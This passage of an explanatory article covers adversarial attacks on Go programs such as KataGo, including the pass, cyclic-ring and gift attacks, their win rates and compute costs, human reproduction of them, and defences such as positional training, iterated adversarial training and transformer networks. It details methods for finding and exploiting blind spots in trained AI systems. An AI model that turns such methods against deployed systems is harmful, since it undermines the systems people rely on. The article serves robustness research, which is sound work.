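A better-supported objection in the same discussion is that KataGo normally searches, and a small amount of search is enough for it to discover what happens if both players pass. With 8 visits, it won about 85 percent of its games against the standard adversary. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search in full still won 88 percent at 8 visits, but only 8 percent at 16 and none at 32 or more. The team estimated that KataGo needs roughly 128 visits to be superhuman. The 2022 abstract reported that the adversary won more than half its games against KataGo with "near-superhuman" search, but these later tests, which used settings closer to real matches, do not support that.

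The pass attack therefore exposed a flaw in how the network chooses moves without search, but not in KataGo as people normally use it. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass while any useful move might remain. The adversary then lost every game, and the researchers trained a new one against the patched program.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary found a weakness that does not depend on scoring rules. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. In one typical game, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary played White.

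1. White's opening moves are poor. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90 percent, and a strong human would also prefer Black's position.
2. At move 20, White starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere White plays near the edges and leaves the centre to Black.
3. Black surrounds the small group. Black's surrounding stones join up with each other and form a closed ring around it.
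4. From move 74, White slowly builds a second wall outside the ring. This takes more than a hundred moves. The ring has White's stones in its middle instead of two safe eyes, so it can survive only if Black captures some of the stones around it or inside it, or connects it to another living group.
5. Black keeps playing elsewhere. Right up to White's move 189, Black could save the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for only a few months might find.
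6. After move 189, Black can no longer save the ring. White eventually captures it, and with it wins a game that had looked hopeless.

In such games, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is far too late to defend.

The adversary began with a different strategy. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, many of which were not rings, but this almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps it relied mainly on rings, though it still struggled against a searching opponent until nearly 500 million, when its win rate rose sharply. A Go expert on the team thinks this happened because the adversary had begun to set traps in which the capture came more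 moves after the decisive mistake, which made the victim's search less likely to find it in time. Here too, steady training under a fixed rule produced a sudden change in match results.

### How often it won

The table shows results for the finished adversary, which used 600 visits per move in every match.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none (patched KataGo) | 1,048 | 100% |
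| 4,096 visits (patched KataGo) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The two results from 50 games are imprecise. At 10 million visits, the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. The games are usually one-sided because the adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap. In the sample games at 10 million visits on the project's page *Cyclic attack*, it won by 90 to 168 points and lost by 128 and 283.

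Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, just under 14 percent of the computation used for the KataGo network it attacked. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's computation, won 94 percent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary played only about a million training games, less than 2 percent of KataGo's total, but many of them required a lot of computation because the victim searched so deeply.

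The attack took little computation only in comparison with the training of this heavily trained version of KataGo. KataGo's original run, which overtook ELF OpenGo, used less than a quarter as much computation as the adversary. With the computation spent on the adversary, the team could have trained a superhuman Go program from scratch, whereas the adversary plays Go badly even though it is good at beating KataGo.

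### The adversary loses to beginners

Wang, a novice at Go, played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points both times. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level, after more than 2,300 games. Its search modeled these opponents as if they moved like KataGo, which may have hurt its play, but the team doubts that a better model of them would have helped much.

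The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, top professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the adversary. This relation is intransitive, like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

Elo ratings cannot describe this loop. The adversary's 97.3 percent score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with only 512 visits is more than 600 points above the top-ranked human. Adding these leads would put the adversary more than 1,200 points above the top-ranked human, yet it is weaker than a novice.

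KataGo's strength is estimated indirectly, from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against professionals and a series of matches between programs. Each step assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to another, and the attack is a dramatic exception to that assumption. The estimated margin is still large enough to leave little doubt that KataGo is stronger than any human in ordinary games.

An essay about the attack is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. That conclusion is fair if a superhuman program must beat every human who has studied its weaknesses. But KataGo is still superhuman in the usual sense, which concerns ordinary games.

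### Other programs and human attackers

To test whether the attack exploited a quirk of KataGo, the team matched the cyclic adversary with two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still simulated KataGo's replies.

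But a novice-level player should win almost none of these games. Wang pointed out that someone who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the top 250 players.

Much stronger evidence comes from Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player. He studied the adversary's games, learned the method, and used it without a computer's help. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot available, a version of KataGo set up by someone outside the team. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

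Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and he beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes him calling the method "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

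Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, reported that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another AlphaZero replica, all badly misjudged test positions with rings of stones. One commenter had said the attack was a problem with a single program, but retracted this after seeing the evidence.

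The adversary won few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo largely because it had learned to steer KataGo in particular into building rings, so its low win rates are weak evidence that those programs are safe. A person who understands the idea can adapt it to an opponent that plays differently.

### What happens inside KataGo's network

To find out why KataGo misjudges rings, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. Each pair had one position with a closed ring and one in which a small change, such as swapping the colour of one stone, had broken the ring. The change made almost no difference to the score, the safety of any group or the best next move, but many versions of KataGo judged the two positions very differently.

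The researchers then looked at the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Each main layer of this KataGo network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Up to layer 25, the activations for closed and broken rings were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board.

The same channels stood out when the team compared the original KataGo with a later version that had trained on ring positions. As a check, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed no unusual difference. These results link the channels to rings, at least in the few positions tested. The error may start in an earlier layer, though, because some differences between the two versions appeared earlier, especially from about layer 21.

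Wu suggests that the network counts the liberties of a ring more than once. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each point on the board receives information only from nearby points at each layer. To count the liberties of a long chain, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. In a line of stones with six liberties, the total stops at six when it reaches the end. In a ring, the total returns to where it started and can count the same six liberties again, rising to 12 and then 18, which would make the ring look much safer than it is.

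Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this account is broadly right. It is supported by the fact that KataGo's error usually disappears when someone breaks the ring, even if the small group inside remains surrounded. But nobody has found the faulty count inside the network, and KataGo also receives liberty counts from a separate hand-written routine, so the full explanation may be more complicated. Convolution cannot be the only cause either, since *Vision transformer*, another page from the project, reports that a Go program built on a transformer is also vulnerable.

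Training on ring positions has made KataGo harder to beat but has not removed the weakness. A new cyclic adversary won 56 percent of its games against a May 2024 version with 65,536 visits, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues report in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024).

### Would more search solve the problem?

With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly, but the results in the table suggest it needs far more search than anyone can use in practice. KataGo still lost most of its games with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

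More search does help, however. The team's Go expert chose ten positions from games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier, weaker version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win that game. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them.

The finished adversary sets deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo had searched less. This delay matters because the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The network still rates the ring as safe until a line of play comes close to the capture, so little prompts the search to look further.

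The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits, about a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments, to find the right move. It chose a losing move in all five. These positions were harder than average, since a deep search had already failed on them.

### Does access to KataGo's network make the test unfair?

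Unlike any ordinary opponent, the adversary played about a million training games against programs that never learned from their defeats, and it could consult KataGo's own network during its search. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the essay's author argued that this search for a weakness is much like the computer preparation that chess players do, and that a win still counts if the winning idea came from a computer. A commenter answered that if someone found a way to beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying a simulation of him millions of times, it would be borderline whether that person had really beaten him.

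The match was certainly unfair as a test of general skill, but the team was looking for a weakness. Their access to KataGo's network explains how they found it, but not why the attack works. Pelrine never consulted the network during his games, and he also beat Leela Zero, which had played no part in the adversary's training.

The adversary also modeled KataGo inaccurately, as a player that does not search, and sometimes lost as a result. In four of ten losses that the team examined, the adversary could have captured the ring but failed to, in some cases because it did not predict that KataGo would defend.

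Attackers could also realistically get this kind of access, since KataGo is free to download and anyone can run as many practice games against a frozen copy as their computing budget allows. A program available only through a website is harder to study this way, but Pelrine's wins show that an attacker can develop a method on a public program and then use it against another.

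## Why did self-play and ratings miss these weaknesses?

KataGo played more than 50 million training games without learning to defend a ring of stones, and its rating did not reveal the problem. Neither self-play nor rating a program involves looking for the opponent that would beat it most often. In self-play, the program meets only opponents that resemble itself, and its rating averages results over whichever opponents it faces.

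### Average results and worst cases

Let u(σ, τ) be the average result of strategy σ against strategy τ, with a win as 1 and a loss as −1, when the players take each side equally often. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy never averages below 0 against anyone. The exploitability of σ is the most that any opponent can win from it:

exploitability(σ) = max over all τ of u(τ, σ).

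If the players don't swap sides, one side may have an advantage even under perfect play. Exploitability is then the gap between the result perfect play guarantees and the player's worst result.

A rating reflects something closer to an average over a pool of opponents,

average(σ) = Σ d(τ) · u(σ, τ),

where d(τ) is the share of games against τ. The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose the members of a pool play rock, paper and scissors equally often. Someone who always plays rock averages 0 against them, and so does someone who picks at random. But the rock player has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because paper wins every time, while the random player has an exploitability of 0.

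A fatal weakness lowers a program's rating only slightly if few opponents know about it. If a program scores 90 percent against its pool and one opponent in a hundred learns a trick that always works, its score falls to about 89 percent and its rating drops by about 17 Elo points. Similarly, OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of its games against the public, even though a few teams beat it more than once.

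Exploitability also has a drawback in Go, because it can give a beginner's program and a very strong one the same score. The game has no luck or hidden information, and the usual half point in White's compensation rules out draws, so one side can always force a win. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, then unless it plays the winning side perfectly, some sequence of moves beats it every time and its exploitability is 1. The beginner's program and the strong one differ in how hard that sequence is to find, which exploitability does not measure.

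Nobody can calculate a program's exploitability exactly for full-size Go, but any opponent's results against it give a lower bound. The cyclic adversary won 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so that version's exploitability is at least about 0.95. A failed search for such an opponent proves much less, since a better search might succeed.

Even a perfect player might not find the weakness. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who is fairly confident that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. He means a perfect player who doesn't know KataGo's particular errors. Such a player has no reason to build a position that looks lost and that only KataGo would mishandle, as the adversary does. Certain endgame puzzles have an exact solver, so researchers can measure the distance from perfect play directly in those puzzles.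 *Analysing KataGo* (2024) found that stronger policy networks chose better moves in them, but that KataGo still had difficulty competing with the solver.

### When results form a cycle

Elo gives each player a single number, so it can only describe players who line up from weakest to strongest. Suppose A scores 90 percent against B, B scores 90 percent against C, and C scores 90 percent against A. If A and B play 100 games, and B and C also play 100, the ratings that best fit the results depend on how often A and C meet.

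| Games between A and C | A's rating lead over C | Predicted score for A against C | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 515 | 95% | 10% |
| none | 763 | 99% | 10% |

If every pair plays 100 games, all three ratings are equal and every predicted win rate is wrong by 40 percentage points. If A and C seldom meet, the ratings fit the other games better, but A appears far stronger than C, even though C would usually beat it. The adversary, KataGo and a novice match A, B and C, since the adversary usually beats KataGo, KataGo usually beats the novice, and the novice usually beats the adversary.

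Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed an extension of Elo in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Each player has a rating r and two further numbers, a and b. The predicted log-odds of player i beating player j, in suitable units, are

rᵢ − rⱼ + (aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ).

The term in brackets can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time. It describes a cycle well once the results are known, but no rating formula can reveal a losing matchup that nobody has played.

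### How self-play confirms an error

Self-play corrects a misjudgement only if games reach the positions where it matters and the opponent punishes it. If a network wrongly rates every ring as safe, the player who could attack a ring uses the same network, so its search gives the attack a low value and it plays elsewhere. The ring survives to the end of the game and its owner often wins. Training then labels the positions with the ring as wins, which reinforces the error. The network also learns not to protect rings, because in these games doing so wastes a turn.

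The random noise in self-play rarely breaks this pattern. It can produce one odd move, but the attack needs a long series of them. If an attack took ten moves and the program chose each independently one time in a hundred, all ten would occur in one game in 10^20.

Rare positions also have little influence on training, because the loss is an average over all positions. If one position in 100,000 contained a threatened ring and the network misjudged each of these as badly as possible, the errors would add only 0.00004 to the average squared error of the value estimate. The real frequency is unknown, but the attack team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes ring-shaped groups as normally very rare.

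KataGo's developers knew of the general problem. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, lists blind spots for unusual shapes and poor judgement of large fights as two weaknesses of modern Go programs. To train KataGo on one exceptionally hard Go problem, the developers started self-play games from positions within it, including positions from solutions people had tried. They did not tell the program which moves people thought best. The new starting positions made the program play out lines it would otherwise have avoided, so the learning rule did not need to change.

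### What theory guarantees

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version to beat the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, this produces an endless cycle in which paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each version beats its predecessor, so a rating calculated from consecutive versions would rise forever without progress. ELF OpenGo's misleadingly steady rating was a mild case of this.

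In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved that year that the players' averages approach perfect play in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player keeps switching moves, in longer and longer runs, but each move's overall share approaches one third.

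Robinson's theorem doesn't cover AlphaGo Zero or KataGo. It concerns the average of all past strategies, whereas people use the latest network. It also assumes that each player finds the best response at every step, while gradient descent only adjusts the current network slightly to improve it. Finally, the theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit, and the known bounds on how long that takes are far too weak to be useful in a game as large as Go.

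Self-play in Go can in principle avoid cycling, because perfect play needs no random mixing of strategies. A program that kept a separate entry for every position, and tried every move often enough, would eventually play perfectly. But 50 million games of about 200 moves contain at most 10 billion of Go's roughly 10^170 positions. For all other positions, the program relies on its network to generalise, and no theorem guarantees that it will do so correctly for rings of stones.

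In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer a reason why self-play works so well despite cycles. They argue that in the games people enjoy, cycles are common among intermediate players and rarer near the top, so a program that keeps improving eventually gets beyond most of the cycles. This may explain AlphaGo Zero's smooth progress. But the cycle in KataGo's results runs from novice level to beyond the best human players, which is hard to reconcile with their account.

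### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind had to deal with cycles in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and armies and see only part of the map. An early attack beats a player who invests everything in economic growth. A solid defence beats the early attack, and economic growth beats a player who spends too much on defence.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe how they trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They started by training a network to imitate people using 971,000 recorded games, rather than starting from random play. That network was already better than 84 percent of ranked players. They then trained a league of twelve agents for 44 days on 32 TPUs each, or about 17,000 chip-days in all.

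The league had three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents**, one for each of the game's three races, were the ones the team wanted to make strong. They played 35 percent of their games by ordinary self-play and most of the rest against past members of the league. The chance of meeting a past opponent was proportional to (1 − x)², where x was the main agent's win rate against it. An opponent that the agent beat half the time therefore came up 25 times as often as one it beat nine times out of ten.
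- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, trained to beat the current main agents. They did not have to play well against anyone else. The team regularly reset them to the imitation network so that they would look for new weaknesses.
- **League exploiters**, two per race, looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole.

The team saved copies of all these agents as they trained, and the main agents had to keep playing against those copies. A main agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would therefore face it again.

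Vinyals and colleagues also tested plain self-play. The resulting agents had a high Elo rating but were more forgetful, and did worse against some of their own earlier versions. A developer who looked only at the rating would have missed the forgetting.

The final AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank, with all three races and rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. It played anonymously on the game's public server, so its opponents could not prepare for it. The test therefore measured AlphaStar's ordinary strength well but gave little evidence of how exploitable it was.

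MaNa, a professional who knew he was facing AlphaStar, beat an earlier version in a live rematch in January 2019, after losing 5–0 the month before. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base and withdrew them, and AlphaStar kept marching its army back to meet them. The comparison with the first match is imperfect, because DeepMind had trained the rematch version for only about a week and had restricted its view of the map. But a human player would probably have corrected this mistake during the game.

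### Warnings from other games

Adam Gleave, who later helped attack KataGo, had found the same kind of weakness in simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), he, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries to beat humanoid figures that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up properly. It fell over and moved its limbs in odd ways, yet the runner lost 86 percent of the time. Training the adversaries took less than 3 percent as many time steps as training their victims.

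When the researchers stopped the runner from seeing where the blocker was, it beat the adversary almost every time. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw, and hardly by blocking. The results also formed a cycle, since the adversary beat the normal runner but lost to the blinded one, which did worse than the normal runner against ordinary blockers.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, first published in 2020, Timbers, Bard and colleagues proposed a general test for such weaknesses. Their method freezes a player and trains a second program, with its own tree search, to beat it. The second program's winnings give a lower bound on how exploitable the player is. In Go, the second program won most of its games against AlphaZero-style programs. The researchers who attacked KataGo used a very similar method against a much stronger program, so the tools for finding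 the weakness existed well before the ring attack.

In the more recent *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an attacker to remove some of the victim's legal actions during the game, as might happen when a part breaks or a software service is discontinued. In the largest poker game, the victim lost 0.09 units per hand with no interference, 0.63 with random removal, and 3.00 against the trained attacker. The trained attacker did more damage mainly because it chose better moments to remove actions. In a smaller poker game, it caused more than twice the loss of random removal even when both affected the same number of situations.

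In another of Kujur's games, a player has to reach a goal on a small grid while being hunted. Always removing the move "up" had no effect, because the player found another route. Removing whichever move mattered most in each position lowered the average reward from 0.70 to −0.58. Testers who tried only fixed or random faults would have thought the program much safer than it was.

Kujur also reports that self-play makes the attack more damaging, plausibly because the opponent keeps learning and can adapt to the victim's forced moves. But taking away good moves changes the game, and even a perfect player would do worse in the new one, so these losses are not exploitability in the strict sense. The change may also be why victims did not recover when they trained longer without those moves.

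### Are there any superhuman Go programs?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses "superhuman" in a strong sense, meaning that no human can beat the program regularly, however well the human prepares. People expect this of top chess programs. By that standard, Pelrine's wins without a computer's help show that KataGo and Leela Zero were not superhuman.

Morse told Lantz that KataGo is "just a Go player" and that anyone who hunts for its mistakes will find some, as they would with a human champion. This is surely true of small mistakes, but it is less convincing for rings, which a person who had played for a few months could have saved. A human champion would also become suspicious after losing the same way once or twice, whereas KataGo's weights stay fixed between games.

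Morse also thinks the argument is out of date, because KataGo has since trained on ring positions and the obvious attacks no longer work. That may be right for human attackers, but a newly trained adversary could still beat the 2024 version. Morse himself believes KataGo misjudges many other patterns, most of them harder for people to understand than rings.

Most of the dispute is about whether "superhuman" refers to average results or to worst cases. A claim about worst cases is much harder to support, because one person with a reliable trick can refute it, however many ordinary games the program has won. Chess programs seem to be superhuman in the worst-case sense mainly because people have searched for such a trick for decades without finding one.

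### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo by two games to one. Shin played Black with a two-stone handicap in every game, and KataGo received half a point of compensation instead of the usual 7.5 or so. Morse puts Shin's advantage at about 18 points.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, then one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to *2점 깔고 도전합니다* (이, 2026). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that KataGo could not calculate while Shin was thinking. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated brief, lists the hardware as four RTX 3090 graphics cards. The organisers do not seem to have published KataGo's number of visits per move.

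| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, which *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) describes as another failure to get past the AI. He began the third game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99 percent chance of winning, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報, 2026). By that estimate, he gave up only 7 points over the whole game.

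The 99 percent estimate makes Shin's wins sound easier than they were, because such estimates come from training games between equally strong players. Morse says FineArt, a strong Chinese program, wins about 90 percent of its casual games against professionals with the same handicap. Those games allow only a minute per move, so Shin's longer thinking time may explain part of his better result.

In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated corner sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He had memorised the correct moves, partly by studying KataGo's own play. He was preparing for a particular opponent, as professionals also do when they play each other. According to Morse, he did not use a cyclic attack or any other adversarial strategy.

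KataGo may not have played as well as it can in a handicap game. It has a special mode for such games, drawing on training in which one side searches more than the other. In this mode, it tries risky moves that a weaker opponent might fail to answer. Morse believes the organisers had turned this mode down, though he was not speaking for them.

The result is compatible with a very large Elo gap. KataGo's estimated lead of more than 600 points over the top-ranked human means that the human would win at most about 3 percent of even games. Elo measures how often a player wins, not by how much. Someone who reliably finishes ten points behind would lose almost every even game but still win often with an 18-point start. Shin seems to have judged his chances similarly before the match. He said that beating AI in an even game was now impossible, that three stones would favour him, and that two were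 worth trying.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) says more accurately that Shin was the first professional to beat it in an official game, and that he did so with a handicap. Pelrine, a far weaker player than Shin, had already beaten KataGo without a handicap.

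## Can the weaknesses be trained away?

So far, training has removed particular attacks but not the underlying weakness. KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions soon after they learned of the cyclic attack, and later versions stopped losing to the adversary that discovered it. But researchers then trained new adversaries that beat the improved program in other ways, usually with a ring of a different shape.

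Most of the evidence comes from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, which Tseng and colleagues first posted in 2024 and published at the AAAI conference in 2025. They included several of the people behind the original attack. They tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Go looked like a favourable case for defence because KataGo plays far better than any human, an opponent can attack it only through legal moves, and a novice can easily learn to stop the cyclic attack.

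### Three meanings of "robust"

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways, because a program can do well by one measure and badly by another.

A program is human-robust if no opponent can trick it into losing where an ordinary competent player would not. The precise definition uses a hypothetical all-knowing observer who can hand single decisions from the program to a human. The program is not human-robust if the human, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The observer chooses which decisions to hand over, so the human does not have to guess when the program is about to make a mistake.

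A program's training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games against it while using no more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can measure this exactly, because there is always another training method to try. A successful attack shows only that the minimum is no higher than the computation the attacker used. For a win rate of 50 percent, the minimum can't exceed the computation used to train the program itself, since a copy of the program would win half the games.

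Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. The natural baseline is how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search is held fixed. If the program must add more search to beat an adversary that plays terrible Go than to beat that copy, it is not correcting its mistakes well.

### Training on hand-made positions

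Since December 2022, KataGo has started some of its self-play games from ring positions. At first these games made up 0.08 percent of the total, and the developers wrote the starting positions by hand, based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. They added more as online players found new kinds of ring, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. By comparison, about 14 percent of KataGo's games start from custom positions of some kind. But KataGo played very roughly 17 million games in the first year of this training, so even 0.08 percent comes to more than 10,000.

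The method had worked before. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner sequence, until the developers added positions from it to the training. When Tseng and colleagues trained a similar program without those positions, it had the same weakness, and the professional Ryan Li exploited that weakness to win a game.

It also worked against the original cyclic adversary, which no longer won any games. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program. Its win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the computation that had gone into the defence. They report those two figures in their introduction without saying how much KataGo searched, and their detailed results are less one-sided. Against the December 2023 version, a retrained cyclic adversary won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536.

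A second adversary found a weakness that has nothing to do with rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo throws away two stones for no reason:

1. The adversary has a group that is dead because it lacks a second eye. KataGo has a stone next to it and pointlessly adds another.
2. The adversary captures both stones with a single move.
3. KataGo would normally recapture one stone, but that would recreate the position from before the gift. A rule called superko forbids repeating an earlier position.
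4. The adversary uses the delay to make its second eye, and the dead group comes back to life.

In one sample game from *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. It began offering harmless gifts at move 206, offered disastrous ones at moves 344 and 366, and lost by 10.5 points. It made these mistakes even though it had trained under superko rules and its network receives the moves those rules forbid as an input.

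The gift adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, well above what this version of KataGo needs to be superhuman. It used only 6 percent as much training computation as its victim. But its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo with the original attack, could copy the gift attack only when KataGo did not search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. The damage follows the gift within a few moves, so a slightly deeper search finds it. With a ring, the attacker can put many moves between the fatal mistake and the capture.

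In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new adversaries to the training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had dropped from 91 percent to 0 at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's from 65 percent to 3 at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained one more adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536.

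The extra training for this last adversary took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7 percent of the computation used to train the KataGo network it beat. The figure rises to 9 percent if it includes the earlier adversaries from which this one was developed, so an attacker who already has a working ring adversary needs far less computation than one who starts from nothing. The large ring was also easier for a person to copy. Pelrine had needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version at 512 visits with the previous attack, but with the large ring he succeeded on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

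### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues made this contest part of the training. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo that had lost to the original attack. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. In its training, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so attacks made up a much larger share than in its official run.

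In every round, KataGo with 256 visits soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it was training on. But it rarely reached 100 percent, and with very little search it remained vulnerable. The final version also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because games from every round were still in its training data.

But the ninth adversary, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Training it, including all earlier rounds, took 26 percent as much computation as training its victim. Like every adversary in the series, it used a ring, though the rings differed in size, position and, above all, the shape of the small group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human, and someone who knew how to beat one adversary could almost certainly beat them all.

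An adversary that evolves alongside the defence may explore only one family of attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore also trained two new adversaries that had not been trained against the intermediate versions of the defence. One started from an early stage of the original adversary, before it had discovered rings. It still developed a ring attack, but this one led KataGo to protect a connection when the whole ring was about to die. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train its victim. The other adversary passed for its first few moves and won 91 percent at the same setting.

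With more search, KataGo did much better. At 4,096 visits, the new adversaries won only 4 and 5 percent of games, whereas the original adversary had won 97 percent against the undefended program. This is the clearest improvement in the study, but it may not last, because progress in training an adversary is hard to predict, as the original adversary's late jump in win rate showed. The ninth adversary in the series also beat KataGo fairly often at 65,536 visits, though it had never trained against more than 512.

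The defence weakened KataGo in ordinary play. The final version was about 107 Elo points below the undefended KataGo and lost to it in 66 percent of games at 4,096 visits, but it was still clearly superhuman.

### Does a different kind of network help?

David Wu suspects that KataGo miscounts a ring's liberties because it relies on convolutions, which combine information from nearby points. KataGo's network also pools information from the whole board into summaries, but a transformer can directly compare any two parts of the board in a single layer. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. It learned entirely from self-play. They estimate its rating at 65,536 visits to be 3,974, slightly above the highest human rating on the same scale.

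The original adversary had never played against a transformer, yet it won 2.5 percent of games against this one at 512 visits. With further training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. That training took 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters as much as the transformer's own training. The result shows that the transformer shares the weakness, but gives little indication of how much compute an attacker would need to exploit a more heavily trained one.

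A transformer with more than 16 layers might evaluate rings correctly, although the 16-layer one also misjudged a ring on a small 11 × 11 board, where processing the whole board should be easier. It gave White an 80 percent chance of winning a position that was won for Black. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate of White's chances dropped to 1.7 percent.

Training longer did not help either. Both the transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to ring attacks as they became stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust.

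Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more encouraging result. Their network, ResTNet, places transformer layers between convolutional ones so that it can process both local shapes and distant connections. They compared it with a purely convolutional network in 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions in which a ring already existed. The convolutional network lost 70 percent of its games and ResTNet lost 24 percent.

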